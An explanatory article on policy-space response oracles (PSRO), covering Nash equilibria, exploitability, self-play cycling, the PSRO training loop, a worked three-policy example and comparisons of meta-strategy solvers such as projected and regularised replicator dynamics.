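# Policy-space response oracles: how a growing population of policies is trained toward equilibrium in multi-agent games

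## Why train a population of agents instead of one?

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method for finding strategies that are hard to beat in games too large to solve directly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). PSRO adds agents one at a time, keeps all of them, and trains each new agent against a weighted mixture of the earlier ones. A simpler method, self-play, trains a single agent against copies of itself and has produced very strong programs for chess and Go. But self-play can fail in games where beating the last opponent does not make a player stronger overall. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest such game, and it is enough to define the terms needed here.

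### Games, policies and equilibrium

In game theory a game consists of players, a set of policies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of policies. A policy is a complete rule for playing. Rock-paper-scissors has only one move, so its simplest policies are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". If a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the first player (rows) receives these payoffs against the second (columns):

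| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The second player receives the same numbers with the sign reversed. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player can gain only what the other loses.

Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over policies from which the player draws one before the game starts. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then against that player rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 1/4 and scissors loses 1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy that earns the most against a given opponent. The best response depends on the opponent, and a player who always chose scissors would beat paper every time.

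A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and policies has at least one. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Every policy earns 0 on average against that mixture, so neither player can gain by changing. Any other mixture can be exploited, as paper exploits the half-rock player. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon. Two half-rock players are in an approximate equilibrium with epsilon equal to 1/4.

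In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the best worst-case result that any strategy can achieve. However, it can fail to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, even though playing paper would win every game.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two players' expected payoffs and π₁ and π₂ for their strategies. Each player's incentive to deviate is what a best response would add:

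δ₁ = max u₁(π₁′, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)

δ₂ = max u₂(π₁, π₂′) − u₂(π₁, π₂)

where the first maximum runs over every strategy π₁′ open to player 1 and the second over every π₂′ open to player 2. Two measures follow:

NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂

Exploitability = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

NashConv and exploitability are both zero exactly when the players are at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper. NashConv, the sum of these gains, is then 2, and exploitability, their average, is 1. If both players instead choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, NashConv is 1/2 and exploitability is 1/4.

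Papers use "exploitability" for two different quantities. In two-player games, Lanctot et al. (2017) used it for the sum, and the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang et al., 2024) describes that usage as common. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart et al., 2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and learning algorithms, divides the sum by the number of players. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) met both conventions when they tried to reproduce published results, and converted everything to the average. In a two-player game, comparing one paper's sum with another's average can make one of two equally good algorithms look twice as good. From here on, exploitability means the average and NashConv the sum. With two players, an exploitability of 0.1 means that one player could gain up to 0.2 if the other has nothing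 to gain.

### Games with many moves and hidden information

Rock-paper-scissors is a matrix game, in which both players choose once, simultaneously, and one small table holds all the payoffs. Poker is a sequential game with hidden information, in which players make many decisions in a row and cannot see each other's cards. The *OpenSpiel* paper connects the two kinds of game by describing rock-paper-scissors played in turns. The first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down, the second does the same, and then they turn both over. When the second player chooses, the first may have written any of the three moves. A set of situations that a player cannot tell apart, like these three, is an information state. In poker, the situations within one information state differ only in the cards the opponent might hold.

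A policy for a sequential game specifies an action, or a probability for each action, at every information state. The number of policies that never randomise is the product of the number of actions at each information state, so it grows very fast as states are added. In an example from *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes software for analysing games, a player with four information states and two moves at each has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies. *What game are we playing?* (2018) uses a toy poker game in which each player receives one of n cards and the betting has two stages. Each player has 2²ⁿ policies, or about 67 million for 13 cards. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026) models a pitcher facing a batter over at most six pitches and puts the number of pitcher policies on the order of 8 to the power 32⁶, which has close to a billion digits.

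A game with this many policies can still be solvable. Bernhard von Stengel's sequence form describes a randomising player by the probabilities of sequences of moves instead of whole policies. For the toy poker game it needs only about 4n numbers, or 52 for 13 cards. Linear programming can then find an exact equilibrium, as long as the computer can store the tree of all possible plays. In the games PSRO is meant for, that tree is too large to store, so we have to work with a small selection of good policies and find them without listing every policy.

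### Learning against opponents who also learn

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an agent. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a reward and observes what has changed. Over many repetitions, the algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to maximize the average total reward. In large games, the policy is a neural network that takes what the player has observed so far and outputs a probability for each action. The network may also give sensible outputs in situations that never came up in training. The theory behind these algorithms assumes an environment with fixed rules, in which the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each outcome. Opponents whose policies never change satisfy this assumption because they can be treated as part of the environment, so reinforcement learning against them is a search for a best response.

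The assumption that the environment stays fixed fails when the opponents are learning too. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain why in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. From one agent's point of view, the probability of reaching a given next state is an average over the other agents' possible actions, weighted by their current policies. As those policies change, so do the weights, and an action that once earned a reward may stop earning one. Even a lone learner has a mild form of this problem, because its estimates of how good a state is depend on its own changing policy. With several learners, the environment also changes from each agent's point of view. The conditions that ensure convergence for a lone learner then usually fail, and the known guarantees cover restricted cases, some of them only games with two players and two actions.

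Agents that train together can also adapt too closely to each other and do worse with other partners. Lanctot and colleagues showed this in a 2017 paper using a small laser-tag game. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched agents from different runs. On one small map, the mixed pairs collected 34.2% less reward than the pairs that had trained together, and on another they collected 71.7% less.

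### Self-play and cycles

Self-play can avoid the moving target by proceeding in stages. The trainer freezes a copy of the current agent, trains a new agent until it beats the copy, freezes the new one, and repeats. The opponent is fixed within each stage, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

Suppose each new agent in rock-paper-scissors is trained only against the previous one. If the first agent always plays rock, the second learns the best response, paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor in every game, but the fourth is the same as the first and loses to the second. A trainer who watches only the score against the predecessor would see steady progress. When two copies of any of these agents play each other, exploitability is 1, the highest value the game allows, and it stays there however long training runs.

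Some reinforcement-learning algorithms cannot represent a randomised policy, and in rock-paper-scissors any policy that does not randomise can be beaten every time. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities a little at a time, can randomise. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that plain versions of these methods generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically instead of settling at an equilibrium.

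Changing the learning rule can help stop cycling. The textbook by Albrecht and colleagues plots two rock-paper-scissors players whose algorithm learns slowly when winning and fast when losing. Their strategies cycle for a while, then settle on playing each move one third of the time. Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy-gradient methods with a strong bonus for randomness did better than PSRO in five games with hidden information. A population is therefore one of several remedies for cycling, and the failure of the simplest self-play is not enough to justify using one.

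### When self-play works

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Such a game has no cycles, so the self-play argument holds. An agent that beats its predecessor also beats everyone the predecessor could beat, including all earlier agents. All other games are nontransitive.

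Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a stricter definition. In their version every agent v has a rating f(v), and its result against w is the difference:

payoff of v against w = f(v) − f(w)

The opponent's rating is only a subtracted constant, so the policy that does best against one opponent does best against all of them. In principle, a trainer could use any single opponent throughout training.

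A fixed opponent stops being useful once the agent beats it almost every time. The Elo system, which rates chess players, converts the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning along an S-shaped curve that is steep when the players are equal and nearly flat when one is far ahead. If an agent already wins 99.75% of its games, a small improvement raises its win rate by only about a hundredth as much as it would against an equal opponent, so the learning algorithm gets almost no signal. Self-play solves this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Balduzzi and colleagues say this is why self-play suits games that fit the Elo model.

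Few real games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any symmetric zero-sum game between parametrised agents such as neural networks is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents are cancelled by losses to others. Cycles often appear when players move simultaneously or hide information, as in poker or the video game StarCraft. Someone training agents for a new game seldom knows in advance how large the cyclic part is.

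### Keeping the old policies

Self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors because it drops earlier agents. The fourth agent can return to rock because paper, which beats it, is no longer in training. Suppose the trainer instead keeps every agent, and a player draws one of them at random at the start of each game. With rock alone, exploitability is 1. Once paper is added, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, and no opponent can average more than 1/3 per game against it. Adding scissors and weighting all three equally brings exploitability to 0. Self-play trains the same three agents in the same order, but its exploitability stays at 1 because it uses only the latest one.

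Training against the mixture also removes the advantage of repeating the cycle. Rock scores 1 per game against scissors alone, but against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, every move averages 0. Because the old policies stay frozen, the new agent trains in an environment with fixed rules, as reinforcement learning requires.

The remaining question is how much weight each old policy should get. Staged self-play puts all the weight on the latest policy. Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, spreads it evenly over all the policies learned so far. PSRO plays the policies in the population against one another and computes the weights from the results.

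## How does the algorithm work, step by step?

PSRO finds its weights by treating the policies it has so far as the moves of a small matrix game. The full game allows every possible policy, while the restricted game limits each player to a population, the set of policies that the run has found for that player. With ten policies in each population, the restricted game is a 10 × 10 table, even when the full game is poker or StarCraft, and a computer can solve a table that small almost instantly. Each iteration solves the restricted game, trains a new policy that does well against the solution, and adds it to the population.

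### The loop

In outline, a run goes like this:

```
give each player one or more starting policies
estimate the payoff matrix by simulated play
compute a meta-strategy for each player from the matrix
repeat until the stopping test succeeds:
    for each player:
        for many training games:
            draw the opponent's policy from the opponent's meta-strategy
            play the game and update this player's new policy
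        freeze the new policy and add it to this player's population
    estimate the missing entries of the payoff matrix
    compute new meta-strategies from the matrix
return the populations and the final meta-strategies
```

Lanctot and colleagues started each player with a single policy that picks actions uniformly at random. A trainer who has a better policy, such as a hand-written program, can start from that instead.

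The payoff matrix holds the expected result of every policy in one population against every policy in the other. In a small game a program can calculate these numbers exactly. In a large one, each pair of policies plays many games and the trainer takes the average. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give a formula for how many games guarantee a given accuracy:

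m ≥ c² ln(2N/δ) / (2η²)

Here m is the number of games per entry, c the distance between the highest and lowest possible payoff, N the number of entries, η the largest error allowed, and δ the accepted chance that at least one estimate has a larger error. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the matrix has 100 entries, about 6,600 games per entry bring all 100 estimates within 0.05 of the true values with 95% probability. An equilibrium of the estimated matrix is then an approximate equilibrium of the exact restricted game, with epsilon at most 0.1. The formula is conservative, as a small auction game that Wellman and colleagues simulated only 20 times per entry illustrates. A similar bound allowed errors of about 5.6, yet no player could gain more than about 0.01 by deviating from the equilibrium they computed, though they acknowledge that luck played some part.

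The trainer uses a rule called the meta-strategy solver to compute a meta-strategy for each player from the matrix, which is a mixed strategy over that player's population. According to the survey by Bighashdel and colleagues, the most common solver computes a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, which linear programming finds quickly when the game has two players and is zero-sum. The choice of solver affects how fast a run improves.

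The new policy then comes from a response oracle, which is any procedure that returns an exact or approximate best response to the opponent's meta-strategy. In PSRO the oracle is usually reinforcement learning with a neural network. Before each training game, the trainer draws one frozen policy for the opponent, and only the new policy learns from the result. Each player has a separate training run, and the runs can happen in parallel. In the 2017 experiments on Leduc poker, a benchmark game with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting, Lanctot and colleagues ran PSRO for at most 20 iterations. They lengthened the training phase from 25,000 games at first to 250,000 later. Of the settings they varied, the learning rate mattered most.

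The new policies add one row and one column to the matrix. If each population had t policies before, the matrix grows from t² entries to (t + 1)², so the number of new entries is

(t + 1)² − t² = 2t + 1

Each player's new policy must play the other player's t old policies, and the two new policies must play each other. With ten old policies each, that makes 21 new entries. The 100 old entries stay valid because frozen policies never change. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options, a single population can serve both. Every policy then averages 0 against itself, and the result of Y against X is the negative of the result of X against Y, so only t of the 2t + 1 new entries need simulation.

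### When to stop

The strictest test for when to stop is whether the populations already contain the best responses. If they do, another iteration would change nothing. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced double oracle, the algorithm that PSRO generalises, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. They found it more convenient to track two bounds on the value of the game, which is player 1's average payoff when both players are at equilibrium.

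Suppose player 1's best response to player 2's current mixture earns 0.3. No strategy can then earn more than 0.3 against that mixture, so the value of the game is at most 0.3. Suppose also that player 2's best response to player 1's current mixture leaves player 1 with 0.1. Player 1's mixture then guarantees at least 0.1, so the value is at least 0.1. The gap of 0.2 between these bounds equals NashConv, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. The run can stop once the gap falls below a chosen tolerance.

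This test needs exact best responses. Reinforcement learning may return a policy that falls short of the best response, which makes the measured gain smaller than the real one, so a run can look finished when it is not. Many runs instead stop after a fixed number of iterations.

A finished run returns a mixture, and playing it requires storing every policy that has positive weight. Keeping only the newest policy would take less storage, and that policy has had the most varied training. Lanctot and colleagues compared the two options in their laser-tag game, using a parallel version of PSRO and again pairing players from separate runs. On two maps the full mixture lost much less reward than the newest policy alone (5.5% against 14.7%, and 8.2% against 27%). On a third map the newest policy alone did slightly better, losing 11.8% against the mixture's 15.0%.

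### Why frozen opponents make an ordinary learning problem

Frozen opponents give the new policy the fixed environment that reinforcement learning requires. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write out the resulting single-agent problem. Let s be the current situation, a the learner's action, b the opponent's action, and σ(b | s) the probability that the frozen opponent chooses b in situation s. The learner then faces these chances of moving to the next situation s′, and these average rewards:

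P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

r̄(s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

Both sums run over the opponent's actions b, and the rules of the game determine P and r. Since σ stays fixed during training, P̄ and r̄ do too, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used.

The learner may need memory, because the opponent draws a whole policy at the start of the game and the learner cannot see which one. In two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent might draw "always rock" or "always paper", each with probability 1/2. Paper is the best first move, with an average payoff of 1/2, while scissors averages 0 and rock −1/2. The first round reveals the opponent's policy, so a learner who remembers it can always win the second, by playing paper against rock or scissors against paper, for an average total of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. Without memory, the learner can do no better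 than playing paper both times, for an average total of 1.

The fixed rules that the learner needs must therefore depend on the whole history of what it has observed. Kuhn's theorem ensures that such rules exist as long as players never forget what they have seen and done, because drawing a complete policy at the start is then equivalent to playing one policy that randomises move by move, with probabilities that depend on the history. In the example, the equivalent policy plays rock or paper with equal probability in round one and repeats the same move in round two. The opponent is still frozen, and finding the best response is still a single-agent problem, but only a policy with memory can solve it. Lanctot and colleagues gave their networks a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from earlier steps of a game.

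### A complete run with three policies

A game with three policies is small enough to follow by hand. It is symmetric and zero-sum, and it works like rock-paper-scissors except that one of the wins is much larger. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 10, and A beats C by 1. The first player's payoffs are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| **C** | −1 | 10 | 0 |

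The run uses exact payoffs, exact best responses and a Nash equilibrium as the meta-strategy. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses exact payoffs and best responses, so that noise from reinforcement learning doesn't affect comparisons between solvers. Both players start with only A.

| Iteration | Population | Meta-strategy (A, B, C) | What A, B and C earn against it | Exploitability | Policy added |
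|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | B |
| 2 | A, B | (0, 1, 0) | −1, 0, 10 | 10 | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | (10/12, 1/12, 1/12) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none |

In iteration 1 the restricted game has a single entry, A against A, so its only equilibrium is for both players to choose A. The oracle searches the full game and finds B, which earns 1 against A. Each player could gain 1 by switching to B, so exploitability is 1. B joins the population, which adds 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 entries to the matrix.

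In iteration 2, both players can choose between A and B. Against A, B earns 1 and A earns 0. Against B, B earns 0 and A earns −1. Both players therefore always choose B. But C earns 10 against B in the full game, so exploitability rises from 1 to 10. This can happen because the equilibrium of a restricted game is computed only over the policies in that game. C then joins the population, which adds 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 entries to the payoff matrix and completes all nine.

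In iteration 3 the restricted game is the full game. To find the equilibrium, call the three weights a, b and c. In a symmetric zero-sum game neither player can expect more than 0 at equilibrium, and if all three policies are in use, each must earn exactly 0 against the mixture:

A earns −b + c = 0, so b = c

B earns a − 10c = 0, so a = 10c

C earns −a + 10b = 0, which agrees with the other two

Since the weights add up to 1, we get 12c = 1, and the mixture is (10/12, 1/12, 1/12). No policy earns more than 0 against it, so the stopping test succeeds and exploitability is 0.

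For the same run, McMahan and colleagues' lower and upper bounds on the game's value would be −1 and 1 in iteration 1, −10 and 10 in iteration 2, and 0 and 0 in iteration 3. The true value is 0.

Policy A has weight 0 in iteration 2 and weight 10/12 in iteration 3. A trainer who deleted A in iteration 2 would have had to find it again. PSRO therefore keeps every policy, including those with weight 0 in the current meta-strategy.

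### Four older algorithms as special cases

The loop does not specify a meta-strategy solver, and different choices turn it into methods that existed long before PSRO. Lanctot and colleagues describe each choice as a vector of probabilities over the opponent's policies. If the opponent has K finished policies, the vector has K + 1 entries, the last of which is for the policy the opponent is currently training. The right-hand column below shows the vector when the finished policies are A, B and C.

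| Algorithm | Vector | With A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | (0, 0, …, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Independent learning | (0, 0, …, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Fictitious play | (1/K, 1/K, …, 1/K, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) |
| Double oracle | a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, then 0 | (10/12, 1/12, 1/12, 0) |

Iterated best response trains each new policy against only the newest finished one. In a symmetric game, this is the staged self-play that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. In the A-B-C game, it trains A, B, C, A and so on, and the exploitability of the latest policy repeats the sequence 1, 10, 1.

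Independent learning can be written in the same notation by putting all the weight on the opponent's unfinished policy. Both players then learn against each other at the same time, so neither has the fixed environment that a frozen opponent would provide. The stored population is not used.

Fictitious play gives every finished policy the same weight. If each trained policy counts as one past play, this exactly matches the 1951 procedure, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play, as Wellman and colleagues explain. The population can then contain the same policy many times, and the number of copies determines that policy's weight, whereas in double oracle the solver sets it. Starting from A in the A-B-C game, fictitious play adds B, then C ten times in a row, then A 108 times (if it breaks ties in favour of a change). It then has 120 policies (109 copies of A,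 1 of B and 10 of C), and exploitability is 0.075. Double oracle reaches 0 with three policies because it can set the weights directly. Lanctot and colleagues note more generally that fictitious play ignores how its policies perform against each other, so it can sharpen its mixture only by producing the same responses again.

On the way there, however, fictitious play's exploitability peaks at 4.5, when the population is A and B with equal weights. Double oracle reaches 10 at that stage. Spreading the weight is slower but gives some protection against policies that the run has not found yet.

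### Where the method came from

Several research communities arrived at parts of this loop separately. McMahan and colleagues were working on robot planning, where a robot had to cross a mapped building in which an adversary had placed sensors at locations unknown to the robot. They treated each route as a row of a matrix and each placement of the sensors as a column, with the robot's loss as the entry. There are far too many routes to list, but once the adversary's mixture of placements is fixed, each spot on the map has a known average loss, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the best route directly. PSRO also computes a best response to a frozen opponent, but uses reinforcement learning instead of a shortest-path search.

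Double oracle grew out of Benders' decomposition, a 1962 technique for solving large linear programs piece by piece. Benders' decomposition led to an algorithm with an oracle for the robot only, which still had to store every possible sensor placement. Double oracle gives the adversary an oracle too, so both sides start with one option and add more as needed. On one map with 328 possible placements, it finished in 47 iterations, so it never considered more than 48 of them. It took 8.4 seconds, while solving the whole problem as a linear program took 104.2 seconds. Finding routes took at least 90% of the algorithm's running time.

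Researchers in co-evolution, where populations of candidate solutions evolve against each other, faced the problem of forgetting. A trait that seems useless at one point can disappear and later turn out to be necessary, as A would have been in the example. In the same year as double oracle, Ficici and Pollack proposed the Nash memory, an archive that stores useful discoveries as a mixed strategy and updates it by computing equilibria among them. It worked only for symmetric games, but *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games in which the players have different options and allowed search procedures other than exact best response.

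The practice of building a payoff matrix from simulations comes from economics and the study of automated trading. Around 2001, researchers began to simulate markets in which a few hand-written bidding strategies competed, record the average profits in a table, and look for equilibria of the table. Wellman (2006) named the approach in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. At first people wrote all the strategies, so the quality of an analysis was limited by the strategies they included. Wellman and colleagues trace the remedy to a 2006 study by Phelps and colleagues of a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. That study used a genetic search to find a new bidding strategy that did well against the equilibrium of the table. In 2009 and 2010, Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to the current equilibrium, added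 it to the table, and repeated the process. The new strategies outperformed the hand-written ones. Their procedure is very close to PSRO with a Nash solver, except that PSRO uses deep neural networks.

The 2017 paper by Lanctot and colleagues joined these lines of work, used deep networks and more iterations than the trading studies, and made the meta-strategy solver replaceable. Bighashdel and colleagues' survey lists three differences between PSRO and double oracle. PSRO can train against any mixture that a solver produces, while double oracle always uses a Nash equilibrium. PSRO accepts approximate responses from any learning or search method, while double oracle needs an exact best response. PSRO also estimates payoffs by simulation, while double oracle requires them to be known. Double oracle ends at an equilibrium of the full game because it can stop only when neither player has a better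 response. That argument depends on the Nash equilibrium, exact best responses and known payoffs, all of which PSRO relaxes.

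## Which mixture of past policies should a new one train against?

The meta-strategy solver gives each old policy a weight that sets how often the new policy trains against it, so the weights largely determine what the new policy learns to beat. Double oracle takes these weights from the equilibrium of the restricted game. Lanctot and colleagues argued in 2017 that this equilibrium is often a poor mixture to train against, and researchers have since proposed many alternatives.

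### How an equilibrium can be a poor target

In the A-B-C game (B beats A by 1, C beats B by 10, A beats C by 1), the equilibrium for a population of A and B puts all the weight on B, so the next policy trains only against B. This does no harm in a game with three policies. In a large game, however, the new policy is a neural network trained only on the situations that come up against B, and it may respond badly to A if A plays differently.

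Lanctot and colleagues describe a new policy trained only against the equilibrium mixture as overfitting to the equilibrium. The policy learns nothing about parts of the game that no equilibrium policy reaches. In games with several equilibria, mostly those with more than two players or non-zero-sum payoffs, it can also fit one equilibrium and miss the rest.

Training against the equilibrium can be slow even when every best response is exact. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give an example with 1,000 policies. The game is symmetric but not zero-sum, and at its equilibrium both players choose policy 1,000 and earn 100 each. A run starts from policy 1, to which the best response is policy 2. Two of the remaining policies earn the following:

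| | Against policy 1 | Against policy 2 | Against an even mixture of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 3** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Policy 1,000** | 0.005 | 0.199 | 0.102 |

When the population is policies 1 and 2, both players choose policy 2 at equilibrium. Double oracle therefore adds policy 3, which scores 0.001 more than policy 1,000 against policy 2. It then adds the remaining policies in order, reaching policy 1,000 last. Training against the even mixture adds policy 1,000 immediately. Wang and Wellman chose the numbers to produce this result, but they also cite a 2009 study by Schvartzman and Wellman in which double oracle approached equilibrium so slowly that even adding random policies sped it up substantially.

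### Equal weights

With a uniform solver, as in fictitious play, the new policy trains against every past policy equally often, however weak. If a run starts from a random policy and has 20 policies so far, the random one still takes up 5% of the training games. A newly added policy that beats all the others also gets only 5%, so the mixture adapts slowly, and more slowly as the population grows.

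### Projected replicator dynamics

Lanctot and colleagues wanted a compromise, in which the weights depend on the payoffs but no policy's weight falls to zero. Their solver, projected replicator dynamics, builds on a model from evolutionary biology in which types that do better than average become more common. Let x and y be the two players' meta-strategies, and M₁ and M₂ their payoff matrices. The weight of policy k changes at these rates:

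dx_k/dt = x_k · [(M₁y)_k − xᵀM₁y]

dy_k/dt = y_k · [(xᵀM₂)_k − xᵀM₂y]

In the first equation, (M₁y)_k is what policy k earns against the opponent's mixture, and xᵀM₁y is what player 1's mixture earns. A policy gains weight if it earns more than player 1's mixture and loses weight if it earns less. The change is also proportional to the policy's current weight.

A program follows these equations in small steps of size δ, which Lanctot and colleagues set to 0.01, and applies a correction P after each step:

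x ← P(x + δ · dx/dt)

y ← P(y + δ · dy/dt)

The correction keeps every weight at or above a floor:

x_k ≥ γ/(K + 1)

Here K + 1 is the number of policies in the mixture and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the trainer chooses. If a step leaves every weight above the floor, P changes nothing. Otherwise P replaces the mixture with the nearest one, in straight-line distance, whose weights all meet the floor and add up to 1. The floors add up to γ, so γ is the share of training games that the solver reserves for exploration. With γ = 0.4 and 20 policies, each policy gets at least 2%, and the solver divides the other 60% according to the payoffs.

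In the A-B-C game with only A and B in the population, γ = 0.4 gives a floor of 0.2. Suppose both players start from equal weights. Against that mixture, A earns −0.5, B earns 0.5 and the mixture earns 0. A's weight changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, so one step of size 0.01 moves the mixture from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4975, 0.5025). After about 140 steps, A's weight reaches 0.2, and the floor stops it from shrinking further towards 0. The next policy then meets A in a fifth of its training games.

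Wellman and colleagues point out that the floor also helps by limiting how much the target can change between iterations. When the target changes drastically, a newly trained agent may throw away what the previous one learned.

### The 2017 comparison

Lanctot and colleagues compared this solver with two older ones. Regret matching adds up how much more each policy would have earned than the current mixture, then sets the weights in proportion to the positive totals. Hedge gives each policy a weight that grows exponentially with its total payoff. In both cases they mixed in a uniform distribution with weight γ. These solvers run for many steps, so one must also choose which step's weights to use. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the average of regret matching's weights over all steps.

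The comparison used Leduc poker and a parallel variant of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of policies simultaneously and estimates the weights from sampled games instead of storing a payoff matrix. Exp3, a version of Hedge that learns only from the policy it has just drawn, replaced Hedge. Projected replicator dynamics had the lowest average NashConv over the last part of training, followed by regret matching and Exp3. Of the exploration rates tested, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv. In a regression over all runs, the solver mattered more with three players than with two. With three players, projected replicator dynamics and regret matching were almost tied, and both did much better than Exp3.

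Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much the trained mixtures won against a fixed opponent, a strategy computed by an established poker algorithm in 500 passes through the game. On this measure, γ = 0.1 was best, and the choice of solver made little difference. A trainer who wants to avoid being exploited may therefore need more exploration than one who wants to exploit a particular opponent.

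All three solvers in this comparison included exploration, and the comparison left out both the exact equilibrium and equal weights. We therefore can't tell from it whether exploration beats double oracle.

### Softening the equilibrium

Bighashdel and colleagues describe several later solvers that regularise the equilibrium, making it less extreme. For games about protecting wildlife, Wang and colleagues (2019) mixed the equilibrium with a uniform distribution over all the policies found so far. Wright and colleagues (2019) trained each new network mainly against the equilibrium, then fine-tuned it against a mixture of earlier targets. This should help it keep skills that matter against opponents that have dropped out of the equilibrium.

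Another option is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who make mistakes. Each player chooses better policies more often, but not always. In the usual form, the weight of policy s is

σ(s) = exp(τ · u(s)) / Σ exp(τ · u(s′))

where u(s) is what s earns against the opponent's mixture, the sum runs over all policies s′ in the player's population, and τ controls how carefully the player chooses. At τ = 0 the weights are uniform, and as τ grows the player concentrates on the best policies. Wang and Wellman tried this solver in Leduc poker. It performed well at first, but its results got slightly worse near the end of the run.

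Regularised replicator dynamics starts with equal weights on all policies and takes replicator steps without enforcing a minimum probability for each policy. It stops when the players' combined gain from switching to another policy in the population falls below a threshold λ. The gain may never fall that low, so the solver also limits the number of steps and returns the best mixture it found if it reaches the limit.

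For a population of A and B in the A-B-C game, the different targets look like this:

| Target | Weight on A | Weight on B | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Projected replicator dynamics, γ = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| Regularised replicator dynamics, λ = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| Half equilibrium, half uniform | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7.25 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, τ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 7.04 |
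| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

C is the best response to all six mixtures, so in this small game the run would add it whichever solver it used. The two replicator solvers agree here, but they treat weak policies differently. If B beat A by 10 instead of 1, the floor would still leave A with a weight of 0.2, while regularised replicator dynamics would reduce it to 0.02, because its threshold preserves a weak policy's weight only while doing so loses little payoff.

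In two-player Leduc poker, Wang and Wellman found that regularised replicator dynamics reached a low NashConv faster than double oracle, fictitious play and projected replicator dynamics. Every stopping threshold they tried, up to 0.6, did better than double oracle. The best was 0.35, so both too much and too little regularisation hurt performance. Stopping after a fixed number of steps worked less well, because the number needed to reach the threshold varied between iterations and was highest in the middle of a run. Regularised replicator dynamics also beat double oracle and fictitious play in matrix versions of four board games, including Hex and Connect Four, and in a cybersecurity game between an attacker and a defender.

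Wang and Wellman ran projected replicator dynamics with a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for each policy, which is practically zero. The γ = 0.4 that worked best in 2017 would give a minimum of 0.02 with 20 policies. Wang and Wellman's margin over this solver therefore shows that stopping early beats running the replicator equations nearly to the end, but not whether it beats a well-tuned minimum.

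Wang and Wellman explain the gains by measuring the targets in the full game. In the restricted game, a regularised target is further from equilibrium than the exact solution, but in Leduc poker it had a lower NashConv in the full game throughout the run. The table above shows the same effect: the exact equilibrium of A and B is the most exploitable of the six. Choosing the mixture with the lowest possible NashConv in the full game did not work as well, partly because that mixture may hardly change between iterations, so the run keeps adding similar policies.

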